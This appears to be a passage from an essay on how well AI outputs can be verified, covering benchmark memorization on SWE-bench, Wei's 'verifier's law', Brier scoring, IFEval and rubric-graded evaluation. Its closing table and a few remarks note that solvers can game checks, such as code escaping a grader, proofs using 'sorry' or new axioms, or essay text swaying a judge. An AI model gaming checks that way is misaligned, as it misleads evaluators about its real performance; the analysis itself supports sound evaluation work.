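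In the first experiment in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), experts showed a model each issue a piece at a time, without the code, and noted any details it supplied that hadn't yet appeared. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear signs of leakage, and for more than 18% the model recalled parts of the fix or the tests. The 65% may include some good guesses, because naming the right file or function counted as evidence of leakage. *Cross-Context Verification*, a paper on detecting memorized answers, cites an earlier study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time for files outside it.

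The second experiment disguised the projects. Software reworded each issue, renamed the project's own files and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. All four models then did worse:

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
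| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Renaming lowered scores more than any other single change, and rewording the issue made little difference. This pattern is consistent with either memorization or ordinary familiarity, since a human expert on Django would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it. In one Django task, the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same patch.

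To test whether the disguise simply made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks that appeared after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is some evidence for their view that the disguise mainly removes familiar cues, but the sample is small. If the disguise had lowered the score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved about 14 or 15 tasks, and chance could easily hide a difference of that size.

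Memorization probably varies a lot between models and tasks. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole programs from a specification, measures the share of 12-token sequences in a model's code that also occur in the public original. This overlap was above 50% on 24 to 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and on none for eight other models. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests models on restructuring existing code, found that passing solutions differed substantially from the developers' changes. Low overlap rules out word-for-word copying, but a model could still remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently.

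*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes a different sign of memorization, which is that a model gives the same solution in every independent session. This test can produce false alarms on easy tasks, where there may be only one sensible fix. It also conflicts with using agreement between programs as a sign of correctness, since consistent answers could come from knowledge, memorization or a repeated mistake.

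A more direct test is to change a familiar problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) did this with elementary-school problems, and some models' performance fell by more than 50%. Those models are now old, but the method still works for new ones. Developers can also leave out tasks they suspect were memorized, as Anthropic did when it reported scores for Claude Opus 4.7, or write new tasks and keep them private. OpenAI recommends private tasks and cites GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. This protects against memorization, but grading is no longer cheap or automatic.

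### Wei's "verifier's law"

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, claimed in 2025 that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. In his view, training works best on tasks with five properties:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
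2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. The verdict closely matches the solution's real quality.
5. It is easy to rank different solutions to the same problem.

One example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can measure any proposed arrangement, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly proposes solutions and improves the best ones, has made progress on problems like this.

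Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular, so the record contains few tasks that could prove him wrong. DeepSeek trained its proof-writing model with judge models, so training doesn't always need a deterministic check, although verifiability seems to help.

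The prediction about all easily verified tasks also depends on what "possible to solve" means. In principle, anyone can find the key to a modern cipher by trying every key, and a program can check each guess immediately. Nobody expects training to make this practical. If "possible" means possible with a reasonable amount of computation, the prediction is much more plausible but less surprising.

Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack the fifth property, because they mark each answer only as right or wrong. He suggests averaging results over many problems. An average can rank models but not solutions to a single problem, so when a model fails every attempt at a hard problem, the average doesn't show which attempt came closest.

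### Is checking easier than producing?

Checking an output can take as much work as producing it, or more. Wei gives several examples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. It would take years to find out whether a diet invented in a minute is good for people. People often cite the problems in NP, such as Sudoku, as evidence that checking is easier, but NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy in general.

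In a more extreme example, Turing proved that no general method can tell whether any given program will stop, even though it is easy to write one that does.

A client doesn't have to accept every correct program. She can ask for one that obviously stops, or for a proof that it stops, and reject anything she can't check. This works well for much ordinary work, where the only drawback is that some correct programs get rejected. It works less well if the author may be hiding something. A tester can confirm that a security hole exists by exploiting it, but to confirm that there are none, she has to rule out every possible attack, and a dishonest author needs her to miss only one.

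Preparation can make checking easier. As Wei says, an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good tests do much the same for code.

### Forecasts, advice and research ideas

Forecasts can be checked with simple arithmetic, but only after the event. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. The Brier score grades that forecast on a scale rather than as right or wrong. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. The model scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better.

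This rule rewards a model for outputting the probability it actually assigns to an event. If the model assigns p but outputs q, its expected score under p is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². The derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected score is lowest, and so best, when q = p. On any one day, a lucky guess of 70% and a careful forecast of 70% get the same score, but over many days good forecasters get better average scores. For forecasts about 2050, nobody can collect that evidence for a long time.

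A program can often catch serious errors in advice without being able to confirm that the advice is good. For example, it can check a recommended dose against the permitted maximum, or look up whether two drugs interact dangerously. Failing such a test is strong evidence against a recommendation, but passing is only weak evidence that the treatment suits a particular patient, who may prefer a less effective drug with fewer side effects.

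A program can search for earlier papers with the same title as a research proposal or confirm that the proposal includes a budget, but usually someone has to do the research to find out whether the idea works.

### IFEval and the parts of writing that a program can check

A program can count the words in an essay, though it can't tell whether the essay is persuasive. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether models follow instructions by using requirements that a program can check, such as length, keywords, capital letters or a particular data format. According to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), tests before IFEval mostly relied on human preferences or judge models, which were expensive and hard to reproduce.

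IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of requirement. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that 305 prompts have one requirement, 179 have two and 57 have three. The benchmark has a strict check and a looser one, which also tests the response without its first or last line so that an opening such as "Sure, here is your essay" doesn't cause a failure.

A prompt might ask for an essay about buses with at least 300 words, no commas, and at least three uses of the word "timetable". A program can check all three requirements perfectly. But a response that repeats the word "timetable" 300 times would pass, so passing shows only that the model followed the three rules. IFEval, which uses prompts with requirements like these, is a fair test of precise instruction following but not of writing quality.

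There is some evidence that following instructions a program can check is a different ability from giving knowledgeable, high-quality answers. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared ways of choosing examples for training a model to follow instructions. The better methods improved results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but not on IFEval, where training on the full data worked best.

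IFEval scores may not even show that a model follows precise instructions in general. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, with 58 new types of requirement, and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of familiar ones. IFBench's developers also released 29 more types for training models, each with a checker that can serve as a reward. But they acknowledge that many requirements set by real users can't be easily verified, and that the requirements a program can check sometimes seem contrived.

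### Rubrics

A rubric divides a vague standard into separate questions, usually with yes-or-no answers. The questions for a letter of condolence might be whether it names the person who died, offers help, and avoids giving advice. The paper *LIFT* (2026) describes several benchmarks that use this approach. InFoBench breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no requirements, some of them about content, and ComplexBench uses both rules and GPT-4 to grade responses to 1,150 instructions.

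A rubric makes more of the standard explicit and lets people see which requirement an answer failed. But a judge model usually still has to answer the rubric's questions, so the verdict also depends on the judge. FollowBench uses strong language models as graders, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) chose FollowBench specifically to cover instructions that code can't check.

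A judge's small mistakes also add up. Suppose a response must meet ten requirements, and the judge is right about each one 95% of the time, with independent errors. A response that meets all ten will pass only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. Partial credit makes each mistake matter less, but then someone has to decide how much each requirement is worth.

Even a judge that applied a rubric perfectly would miss some of what makes a response good. A letter of condolence can meet every requirement and still sound cold, or break one and be moving. *LIFT* adds that existing rubric benchmarks measure richer behaviour than purely automatic ones, but that people had to write them by hand, which makes them hard to extend to new subjects. Expert graders are still the better choice when overall quality matters most, despite their cost and disagreements.

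### Which premises hold for which tasks?

The answers below describe typical cases, and a careful tester can improve many of them.

| Task | Is the written standard complete? | Can a program evaluate all of it? | Are the stored answers or tests right? | Is the verdict repeatable? | Is the check safe from the solver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 expression | Yes | Yes | None needed | Yes | Yes |
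| Final answer in mathematics | Yes | Usually, but some equal formulas are hard to recognize | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Program with a formal proof | Only if the specification says what people want | Yes | None needed | Yes | Yes, if the checker rejects `sorry` and new axioms |
| Function with unit tests | Usually | Only on the chosen inputs | Usually | Usually | Only if the grader isolates the code |
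| Fix to existing software | Often not, since maintainers want more than working code | Only partly | Often not | Only in a fixed environment | Only if the grader isolates the code |
| Agent's errand | Rarely, because of side effects | Partly, from logs and the final state | Varies | Only in a simulation | Hard to ensure |
| Format instructions | Yes | Yes | None needed | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast | Yes, with a scoring rule | Only after the event | Usually | Yes | Yes, unless the forecaster can affect the event |
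| Essay with a rubric | Only partly | No, most questions need a judge | The rubric may be wrong | Not always | No, the text can sway the judge |
| Medical advice | Only partly | No, but it can catch some errors | Experts may disagree | Varies with the reviewer | Varies with the reviewer |
| Research idea | No | No, someone has to do the research | Nobody knows the answer yet | Varies with the reviewer | Varies with the reviewer |
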